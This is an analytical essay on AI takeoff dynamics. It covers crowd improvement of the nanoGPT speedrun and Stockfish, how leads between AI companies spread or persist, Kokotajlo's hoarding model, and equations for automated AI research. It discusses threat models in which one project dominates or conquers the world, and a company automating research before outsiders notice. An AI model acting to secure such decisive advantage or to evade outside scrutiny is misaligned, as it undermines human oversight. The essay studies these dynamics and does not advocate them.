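Duplicated work is one cause. Suppose 100 improvements are waiting to be found, and each developer picks one at random without telling the others. Ten developers will find about 9.6 different improvements, and 100 developers will find about 63. Ten times as many developers find 6.6 times as many improvements, so λ is 0.82. With 1,000 developers the total rises only to nearly 100, so λ over that range is 0.2. Duplication lowers λ further as more developers choose from the same set of ideas.

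Some work also has to happen in order, because nobody can tune a new component until someone has built it. Developers may have to wait for the same chips, and a large group spends more time finding out what everyone else is doing.

Nobody has measured λ for AI research. People who follow the field closely tend to guess 0.4 or 0.5 for modest changes in the number of researchers, and about 0.7 for very deep cuts, since a small group has less duplicated work to lose. They base these guesses on impressions of how much more a bigger team gets done. The guesses imply that about 94% of AI researchers, chosen at random, would have to quit before overall progress halved, partly because computing power would keep growing without them.

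That calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, but many people in the field think they differ greatly in value. Some guess that the best researchers at a leading company are worth 10 to 50 times as much as the weakest ones in good standing. If so, losing the right hundred people would do far more damage than losing a random thousand, and opening a system to 100,000 ordinary developers would speed up progress by less than you would expect from the headcount.

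*Diminishing returns* depend on how much people have already found, which makes them separate from the parallel-work penalty, which depends on how many people are looking at the same time. At λ = 0.5, a hundred people working for one year get as far as one person working for ten years, with ten times the labour. The next improvement is then equally hard for the group and the lone developer, because they have already made the same ones.

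### From 45 minutes to under seven seconds

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun provides the most detailed record of many developers improving one AI system. In May 2024, Karpathy's code could train a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) invited anyone to do it faster on the same chips.

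The trained model must predict a fixed collection of web text with an average error of 3.28 or less. At that level, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens. Contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs that such a good result would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the true average missed the target.

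By December 2024 the record was down to 3.57 minutes. In October 2026 Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, brought it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, about 400 times as fast as the original. Counting from the published lists of records, that took 92 improvements:

| Stage | Record | Improvements | Median cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2024 | 45 minutes to 3.57 minutes | 16 | 10% |
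| From January 2025, except the last two | 214 seconds to 67.6 seconds | 74 | 1% |
| Next-to-last record, a bundle of at least six changes | 67.6 seconds to 39.9 seconds | 1 | 41% |
| Brunborg's record, October 2026 | 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds | 1 | 83% |

Typical gains shrank tenfold after the first seven months. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when it started to fall again. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from that period and estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changed the model or its training and saved about 19 seconds in total. The other six made the code run faster and saved about nine.

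By spring 2026, saving even half a second took a lot of work. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three students on a Yale course tried about two dozen ideas, including new optimisers, training schedules and network designs. They gave each idea one run, which was enough to reject about a third, and tested most of the rest with eight runs. Several failed because the existing recipe already solved the same problem in another way. For example, the students added a place for the network to direct its attention when no word was important, but the marker at the start of each document already served that purpose.

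The idea that worked took about fifteen lines of code. When a word passes through an attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to each other, the result partly repeats information the network already has about that word. The students subtracted some of the repeated part and let the network learn how much to subtract in each place. This saved about 0.6 seconds out of 82. djdumpling explains the many failures by saying that a replacement has to work better than a part experts have tuned for months, while an addition only has to help.

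More people joined as the gains shrank. By February 2025, about ten people had cut the training time 15-fold in eight months. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 36 contributors by March 2026, but the time only halved over those 13 months. Companies take part as well as volunteers. According to TMTPost's *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录*, a team from the Chinese company Caiyun Technology set two records with designs it had already presented at research conferences.

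The later contributors had a much harder starting point, so the slowdown could come from diminishing returns, the parallel-work penalty or both, and it doesn't show that extra people were useless. Separating these causes would require giving a large group and a small group the same starting code and keeping the groups from seeing each other's work. The number of contributors is also a poor measure of effort, since the list leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

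The contestants found most of the ideas they used in existing work. METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these give roughly the 31-fold total speedup at that point. One record cut the time by 30% by switching to a newly released library. So a crowd can be very good at finding and combining what a wider field has already produced, but it would progress more slowly if that field stopped publishing.

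Brunborg's record saved a larger share of the training time than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined, even though gains had been shrinking. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a huge table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Nobody had properly explored this approach before, and the diminishing returns had come from the approaches people had been exploring.

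The hints also make it less clear what the contest measures. On familiar passages, such as a few lines of *Moby-Dick*, Brunborg's model has an error of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the total gain, though, comes from more ordinary phrases. Looking up common continuations is a legitimate way to predict text, but it is less likely than a better optimiser to help a model reason about something new.

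At least one find proved useful in much larger models. Jordan and Bernstein introduced the Muon optimiser in the third record. Models trained with it learn from each example about 1.5 times as efficiently as with the standard method, and it adds less than 2% to the running time. METR notes that the makers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Jordan and colleagues also used the whole October 2024 recipe to train a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. They accept that some of the other tricks probably won't work at larger scale.

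A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, and doubted that it would produce much that leading companies could use. Muon shows that the contest can produce something useful to them, but it is a single prominent success among about 90 improvements, and the commenter may be right about most of the others.

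The gains seem to come from better learning methods rather than faster code. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that nearly all the speed-up came from needing fewer calculations. Byrnes suspected that much of what companies report as algorithmic progress is engineers adapting software to new chips, but contestants still found plenty to improve in a contest where everyone uses the same eight chips.

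### Thirteen thousand changes to a chess program

Volunteers have been improving the chess program Stockfish in a similar way for much longer. Until 2013, one person ran the tests for proposed changes, which a developer in the discussion *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* called "a real bottleneck". More people writing changes would only have made the queue longer, so λ for the project was close to zero.

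The project then launched Fishtest, a system that spreads the testing across volunteers' computers. In each test, the new version of the program plays the old one. At launch, a change had to pass a test of 16,000 fast games and then one of 60,000 slower games. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and an advantage of one point means scoring about 50.14% instead of 50%. If half the games are draws, 60,000 games measure the difference between two versions with a typical error of about one point.

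For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Its contributors' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. By version 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

With so many attempts, many useless changes can pass a test by luck. If all 13,000 proposals were useless, a test that wrongly approves 5% of useless changes would pass about 650, more than three times as many as the team kept. Requiring each change to pass two independent tests with that error rate would reduce the number to about 33.

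The project's rules also make it easier to tell which changes help. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks contributors to keep changes small and test one idea at a time. A change that passes still needs a review, and a complicated one has to bring a large benefit. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* lets contributors combine changes that narrowly failed, but only two at a time and only trivial ones, such as a new value for a setting. Without a limit, somebody could keep combining failed changes until one combination passed by luck.

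A sceptic at the launch argued that fine-tuning alone would not make Stockfish much stronger, and that the program needed bright ideas about how to evaluate positions and search through moves. The sceptic was partly right, since version 15 included a new generation of the neural network that evaluates positions, and the use of such networks came from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But a neural network also has thousands of details to get right, and Fishtest can check those too. Even after years of improvement, Stockfish 17.1 was up to 20 Elo points stronger than the version before it, enough to score about 53% against it.

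### What a crowd needs from a test

In both projects, a student or a company can submit a change, and the maintainers don't need to trust the contributor or know how skilled they are, because a test shows whether the change works. The test has to be cheap enough for ordinary contributors to run and quick enough to allow many attempts, and others have to be able to check the result.

In the speedrun, progress made testing cheaper. At $3 an hour for each chip, eight runs of the original 45-minute program would have cost $144. When a run took 80 seconds, eight of them cost about $4, not counting a few minutes of preparation. But if random variation stays the same, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, and one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. A group's work can therefore slow down even when good ideas are still plentiful, because the group can no longer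 tell which ones are good.

No measure of general ability is as clear as the result of a chess game. A change might make a system better at law and worse at medicine, and developers would have to decide whether that was an improvement. Published tests also lose their value when their questions end up in training data. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then volunteers have to rely on whoever holds the test to run it.

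Rare failures are especially expensive to measure. Suppose a developer finds a way to halve a general system's running cost but worries that the change has raised its failure rate from 1% to 1.2%. The developer would need to try each version on about 43,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of statistical confidence. Fishtest's longer stage uses more games than that, 60,000, but each chess game costs a tiny fraction of a cent. If each task used $1 of computing, the comparison would cost $86,000, and tasks that take a skilled person days would cost far more. Running both versions on the same tasks would somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed.

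Mathematics and programming have good tests that need no human judge, so AI systems can use them too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unassisted attempts by AI models at an optimiser version of the speedrun. The best attempt closed 82% of the gap to the human record.

Extra developers would help least with abilities that take years to test, such as running a company or looking after a patient. Even with full access to the system, each developer would spend most of their time waiting for results. For the same reason, these may be the last abilities the first general system acquires.

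Hanson expected early work on a first general system to mainly make it cheaper. A crowd of developers would be well suited to that, since cost is easy to measure and many savings can be tested on a small part of the system. Checking that the cheaper version can still do everything else takes more resources, and a company with a large cluster and millions of customers can do it far more easily than a volunteer with one graphics card.

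## How improvements spread and how long a lead lasts

A company that finds a better way to train or run a general system is ahead only until its rivals find or copy it. Its *lead* is the time the rivals would need to get to where it is now. Hanson guessed that the first project to succeed would be about a year ahead of the others. Whether such a lead lasts depends on what rivals can learn from the leader and how soon.

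### How a find gets out

Publication gives rivals the method, usually with some evidence that it works. In 2026 Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published experiments on attention residuals, a technique that lets each layer of a network draw on the outputs of earlier layers. A version that groups the layers into blocks matched an ordinary model while using 20% less training compute, a compute multiplier of 1.25. Moonshot used it in Kimi K3, but rivals could try it too. Testing such a method on small models takes days or weeks. Getting the full benefit usually takes months, because a change to a network's design has to wait for the next big training run.

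People who change jobs take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which settings to try first and which promising ideas failed. If one experiment in a hundred succeeded, someone who remembers which one can spare their new employer the other 99. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released a competing model about two years later. California, home to several leading AI companies, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor, so a move may take only weeks. But one person knows only part of a large project and can't lawfully take the code or the data.

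When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals get its abilities almost at once. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes a little over an hour to download over a one-gigabit connection. Rivals can then study the network's design and train it further, but they don't get everything they need to make the next model. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the browser maker Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases. None included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. This omission is serious if better data explains much of recent progress.

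Distillation passes on one model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, prepared with its reasoning model R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics. Buying that many answers from another company would cost only $40,000, at 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens. The buyer still wouldn't learn how the other company trained its model, and couldn't start until that company let outsiders use the model. Some companies also hide a model's full reasoning and show only a summary, which gives a rival less to train on.

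Rivals can also find the same improvement independently, and they have more reason to look once they know it exists. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without fully explaining its training. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that DeepSeek was faster than many American companies. A trick stops being secret once one rival finds it and publishes it. If each of ten rivals has an independent 20% chance of finding a trick within a year, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will.

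A rival can steal a model's code and training data as well as its weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, told the 80,000 Hours podcast it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. Stolen secrets don't always help quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but made its first bomb four years after the United States did. Stolen weights are useful sooner, because a thief with enough chips can run them the same day. But the thief has a copy of only one model, and starts to fall behind again when the owner improves it, unless the spying continues.

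### Could one AI use another's improvements?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI projects could share improvements even if they wanted to. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody writing an AI program could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in, and that every project had its own design. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, and their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Even two AIs running identical code would need a special language to exchange what they had learned.

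Yudkowsky thought that changes to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. An AI could modify itself much more easily than it could adapt the same change for a rival with a different design. The benefits of each improvement would therefore stay with the project that made it, as would any further improvements it made possible. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as very general algorithms and AIs built from the same design so that they could share improvements. Very sophisticated AIs could also work out how to use each other's methods, but he expected the takeoff to have started by then, because such AIs could also do AI research.

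Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies start out in many forms and then settle on a few. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. In his view, visionaries prefer their own incompatible designs, but commercial developers try to match standards so that they can use each other's work. Hanson also thought AI would need a vast amount of knowledge, which a group that shares could accumulate faster than a loner starting from scratch. He thought it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right design, and he admired Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

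Earlier in the debate, Hanson had listed factors that make competitors more or less unequal. He said leaks and shared standards reduce the winner's advantage, because others can copy the best design and understand what they copy. He believed this was why farming and industry had spread fairly widely, while one form of life seems to have wiped out all the others.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Nearly all the leading language models are Transformers, so a method that works in one has a good chance of working in another. That is how the Muon optimiser could go from the speedrun into Kimi K2. But he was wrong about raw data, because language models got most of their knowledge from huge amounts of text, with a fairly general design and little hand-entered knowledge.

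Yudkowsky was right that learned knowledge is hard to move directly. Nobody can cut a skill out of one company's model and paste its parameters into a model another company trained separately. Developers do sometimes merge the parameters of models that started as copies of the same one, which is close to the exception he allowed. He didn't expect ordinary text to work so well as a shared language, which lets developers train on another model's answers even when they can't use its parameters. He came close to this idea when he wrote that cheap computing makes it easier to share data and let each AI do its own learning.

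Overall, today's AI is much closer to what Hanson described. That might change if a new kind of system replaced language models. Hanson says that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms, so the first developers of a brain-like AI such as the one Byrnes expects might have little to borrow from each other. They could still exchange data, and a rival that learned what the successful design was could copy it.

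### How far behind the followers are

The simplest way to measure a lead is to take the best open-weight model and find how long ago a closed model first did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used overall test scores, and Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests. Mozilla used the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions are secret.

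| What they measured | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

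The best model in December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months, so the general lag has been fairly steady. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Interconnects judged that the gap had narrowed to three to five months, from six to nine.

Lags are longest on private tests, probably because developers can train for the public ones. The private figure is therefore likely to be more accurate for tasks that no well-known test covers.

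The lag of any single model is uncertain, and averages over many models are more reliable. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to pass that level. But its confidence interval runs from about 148 to 159, which covers almost the whole range from a little below GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025) to GPT-5.5 Pro (released three days after Kimi K2.6).

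All of these measurements also compare released models, which companies have usually been testing and using for some time before release. Suppose the leader keeps each new model to itself for five months and its open-weight rival does so for only one. If the public lag is three months, the rival is really seven months behind. The public figure would be accurate only if both waited equally long, and leading companies have more reason to wait because they test for more dangers and can use a strong model in their own research.

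Sometimes outsiders can't measure a model. Epoch AI's data list an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no score. If a company kept the first working general system to itself, rivals couldn't distil it, and nobody could estimate the company's lead from public tests.

### Advantages that don't spread

Rivals who learn a method still need the chips to use it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the advantage of better methods from that of more compute. They took the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the release date, the developer and the particular model. Ten times as much compute raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of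 2.2, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

The study found that DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score, and Microsoft about 60 times less. Methods that everyone could use improved by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. So a company that has a good method doesn't always use it, or can't use it in every model.

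But at the frontier, these advantages mattered much less than computing power. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The compute used for the top models had grown nearly 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues conclude that companies and countries are unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute than their rivals.

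Followers kept reducing the compute they needed during this time. If the compute required for a given ability falls 20-fold a year, as the catch-up estimates suggest, a 2.3-fold advantage in efficiency gives a lead of a little over three months. A 60-fold advantage would give a lead of about 16 months, but in the study, advantages that large appeared mainly among small models.

Some of a developer's "secret sauce" may also come from other models. The study counts only the compute that developers spent on each model itself, so a company looks extremely efficient if it trains a small model on a big one's answers, a method called distillation. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that other models had written, so Microsoft's efficiency figure probably includes the benefit of distillation. The data end in March 2025, when training models to reason was still fairly new, so the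 balance may have changed since then.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that only publishes weights doesn't see how people use its model, and it can't learn this from research papers.

Suppose instead that every method spreads immediately and the leader's only advantage is money. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose budget never changes. Both get better methods and cheaper chips at the same rate. Whether the poorer developer catches up depends on how one measures performance.

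If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach it, so the gap between them shrinks to zero. The gap in a measure without a maximum closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is effective training compute. Log log *C* grows extremely slowly, since squaring *C*, for example from a million to a trillion, adds the same small amount whatever the starting point. Most measures without a maximum grow faster than that, so the richer developer keeps its advantage on those.

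Error rates show how much the choice of measure matters. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose both developers' models initially fail at 10% of tasks. At Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for methods, hardware and spending, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year on a fixed budget and 11.25-fold on a growing one.

| Year | Failures, fixed budget | Failures, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
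|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 1.7 points | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.24% | 0.7 points | 4.1 |

After ten years, the poorer developer's model scores almost as high as the richer developer's on a test marked out of 100. But it still fails four times as often, which is a big disadvantage for anyone who wants to leave a model working alone for weeks.

The two ways of measuring apply at different stages of a takeoff. Matching a skilled person is a fixed standard, so developers on modest budgets should eventually reach it, perhaps not long after the leader. Ability far beyond the human level has no obvious maximum, and at that stage the developer with the most compute could stay ahead even without secrets.

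### What happens when projects hoard ideas

Kokotajlo made a simple model of secrecy in 2019, while arguing that one project might come to dominate the world even in a gradual takeoff. In the model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own ideas and whatever others publish, and the more it can use, the faster it finds new ones. He first concluded that a leader that hoards its ideas would keep pulling further ahead. Later he realised he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

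To illustrate the difference, suppose the leader can use 200 ideas and its rivals can use 100. In each case below, the rivals' stock doubles every year, so they start a year behind.

If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the leader's stock and its rival's both double every year. After three years, the leader has gone from 200 ideas to 1,600 and the rival from 100 to 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival still needs only one more year to reach 1,600. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

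Now suppose that the leader keeps its ideas secret and its only rival publishes. In the first year the leader finds 200 new ideas and also gets the 100 that the rival finds, which brings it to 500 ideas against the rival's 200. After three years the leader has 2,800 and the rival has 800, and the rival would need about 22 months to reach 2,800.

The result changes again if the leader faces ten rivals that all publish and are each as good at research as it is. Each project finds one new idea a year for every ten it can use. Together the rivals still double their shared stock every year, but the leader adds only 20 ideas of its own in the first year. After three years the leader has about 1,007 ideas and its rivals have 800. It is 207 ideas ahead, up from 100, but its lead in time has fallen to four months.

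| Who hoards | Leader's ideas after three years | Rivals' ideas | Gap in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 12 months |
| The leader, while one equal rival publishes | 2,800 | 800 | 2,000 | 22 months |
| The leader, while ten equal rivals publish | 1,007 | 800 | 207 | 4 months |

This last case is close to the one that changed Kokotajlo's mind. When most of the ideas a leader uses come from outside, its rivals get most of its progress too. The leader still keeps some lead, because it always has some recent ideas that nobody else knows. In the example, the lead eventually settles at a little under two months, and a smaller starting lead would grow to that level.

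The lead keeps growing only if the leader could do at least as much research as all its rivals together, given the same ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the world puts much less thought into any one problem than its population suggests, because few people are scientists, few scientists work on the same problem, and they often repeat each other's work. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy its AI enough computing power to compete with all the scientists working on a problem. That is harder to believe of AI research in 2026, which attracts enormous sums and already uses a great deal of computing power.

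Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably come to dominate. If rivals double their stock of discoveries every year, a leader that makes 30% of all new discoveries eventually holds a steady lead of about six months.

The model assumes that no two projects make the same discovery, that nobody leaks, and that only ideas matter. Christiano objected that projects also need to trade, because a company that refused to sell anything useful would soon have less money for chips than competitors that sold their products. He thought compute, energy and data drove most AI progress. Another reader replied that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do much the same. But customers with access to an AI system can train their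 own models on its outputs, so a leader can't sell access and keep its abilities entirely to itself.

Rivals may also stop publishing once they see that the leader uses their work without sharing its own. Everyone then keeps their improvements secret, as in the model's first case, and the lead stays the same. Governments could try to end this secrecy. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo proposed slowing AI research and making it completely transparent. If that worked, a leader would have only its chips, data and staff to keep it ahead.

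### What a month is worth

When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. If the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

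Kokotajlo applied this reasoning to war. He believed that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. If AI made progress 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough. Leads of that size are common in technology today.

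The length of a lead may change when progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and has twice as many ideas as its rival, and progress then accelerates until ideas double every month. If each project speeds up only when its own research reaches a certain point, the leader gets there a year early. Its ideas double twelve more times before the rival arrives, so it then has about 4,000 times as many as the rival. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because a third company starts to sell them a better research tool, the leader still has only twice as many ideas. The rival can now reach the leader's current total in a month, so the lead has shrunk from twelve months to one.

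Kokotajlo compares a speed-up that everyone shares to a strong wind blowing on two cars in a race. The more of its speed a leader gets from published research and tools that anyone can buy, the more its lead shrinks as the whole field accelerates. A leader that builds its own tools and keeps them secret has a better chance of keeping its lead in months, and each month of that lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up.

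Some of the ways ideas spread would also become less useful to followers. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. If a researcher takes three months to change jobs, the field improves in that time by a factor of 1.4 when methods improve fourfold a year, and by a factor of 3.2 when they improve 100-fold a year. At the faster rate, more of what the researcher knows is out of date. Distillation could keep up better because it depends mainly on computers, but only while the leader keeps selling access to its newest models.

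## When AI systems find the improvements themselves

Hanson expected a large community of engineers to find the thousands of small improvements that follow a first success. Carl Shulman replied the same day, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), that the first developer could create such a community by copying emulated engineers. He started from the point in Hanson's story where an emulation costs less to run than a skilled worker's wages. Emulation engineers are skilled workers, so if the project has scanned its own, it can run another copy of one for less than it would pay an outsider, who would also have to learn how the design works. A copy can run at high speed until it has mastered a new subject, and the project can then duplicate it many times, which requires more computers but no more experts.

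Shulman didn't dispute that most gains would come from small improvements, but he argued that one developer could find them alone. He guessed that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people of widely varying ability. A government could lend the project enough of the country's server farms to run millions of copies of its best people. Each efficiency gain the copies found would let the same computers run more copies, which would look for further gains.

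Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He answered that profits make a developer rich, but anyone with money can pay for research. He added that an emulated engineer isn't cheap for its owner either, because the owner gives up the fee a customer would have paid for the same hours. Shulman replied that as long as only one project knows how to make a cheap emulation, it gets far more research per dollar than anyone else.

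Shulman's argument holds until rivals can rent the same AI workers, and then Hanson's does. AI companies sell access to their models, but they use them internally first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company could therefore automate much of its research before outsiders noticed.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many copies one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about tenfold in either direction.

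That figure assumes an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. So if the first working general system is very expensive to run, Shulman's argument doesn't apply until someone makes it cheaper, and people would do much of that work.

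### When progress speeds up and when it slows down

Economists describe this feedback with a formula that they also use for ordinary research:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *L* is the amount of research labour, and Ȧ is the speed at which *A* rises. The exponent λ describes the parallel-work penalty, and β describes diminishing returns. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

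Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

Efficiency, *A*, grows faster with more research labour, *L*, and more slowly as gains accumulate. While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, a change that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the company run twice as many. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Researchers usually quote the ratio *r* = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

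Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Once they have written a certain number of papers, their efficiency doubles, which doubles their number.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
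| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. When each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. No real system could do that, because there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, and *r* has to fall below 1 as the software approaches that limit.

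In a simpler version that Shulman wrote down in 2008, research accumulates at a rate of *h* × *e*, where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The value of *e* rises as research accumulates. If it rises as a power of accumulated research, ten times as much hardware only makes everything happen ten times sooner, though Shulman thought it could turn steady growth into an explosion. Whether progress accelerates depends on the exponent, which equals *r* when there is no parallel-work penalty.

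Even progress that is slowing down can be fast at first. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Forethought calculates that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together give about a 30-fold gain in ten months. If *r* is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes about five days.

Researchers estimate *r* from past progress. When efficiency grows steadily, *r* equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research labour. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, though the plausible ranges for two of them extend well below 1. Averaging the three gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

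The λ in that calculation looks wrong. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, when working in parallel should make it less than twice as fast. People who follow the field tend to guess 0.4 or 0.5. Only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth, so the same history also fits a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.36. With those values, progress would still accelerate, but it would take more than three and a half years and 24 doublings of software efficiency to become ten times as fast. Software would then be about 17 million times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 500 times in the original calculation. A first general system may well not have that much room for improvement on fixed hardware.

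The formula also treats efficiency in training a model and efficiency in running one as the same thing. The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model, but the historical estimates measure how much it takes to train one. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips.

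A further assumption is that AI can do every part of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology, which lets AI do more research with each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in the paper's model are hard to substitute for one another, so a lab can't make up for a missing one by doing more of the rest. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and every step had to wait for the one before, infinitely fast AI would make the process only ten times as fast.

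### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

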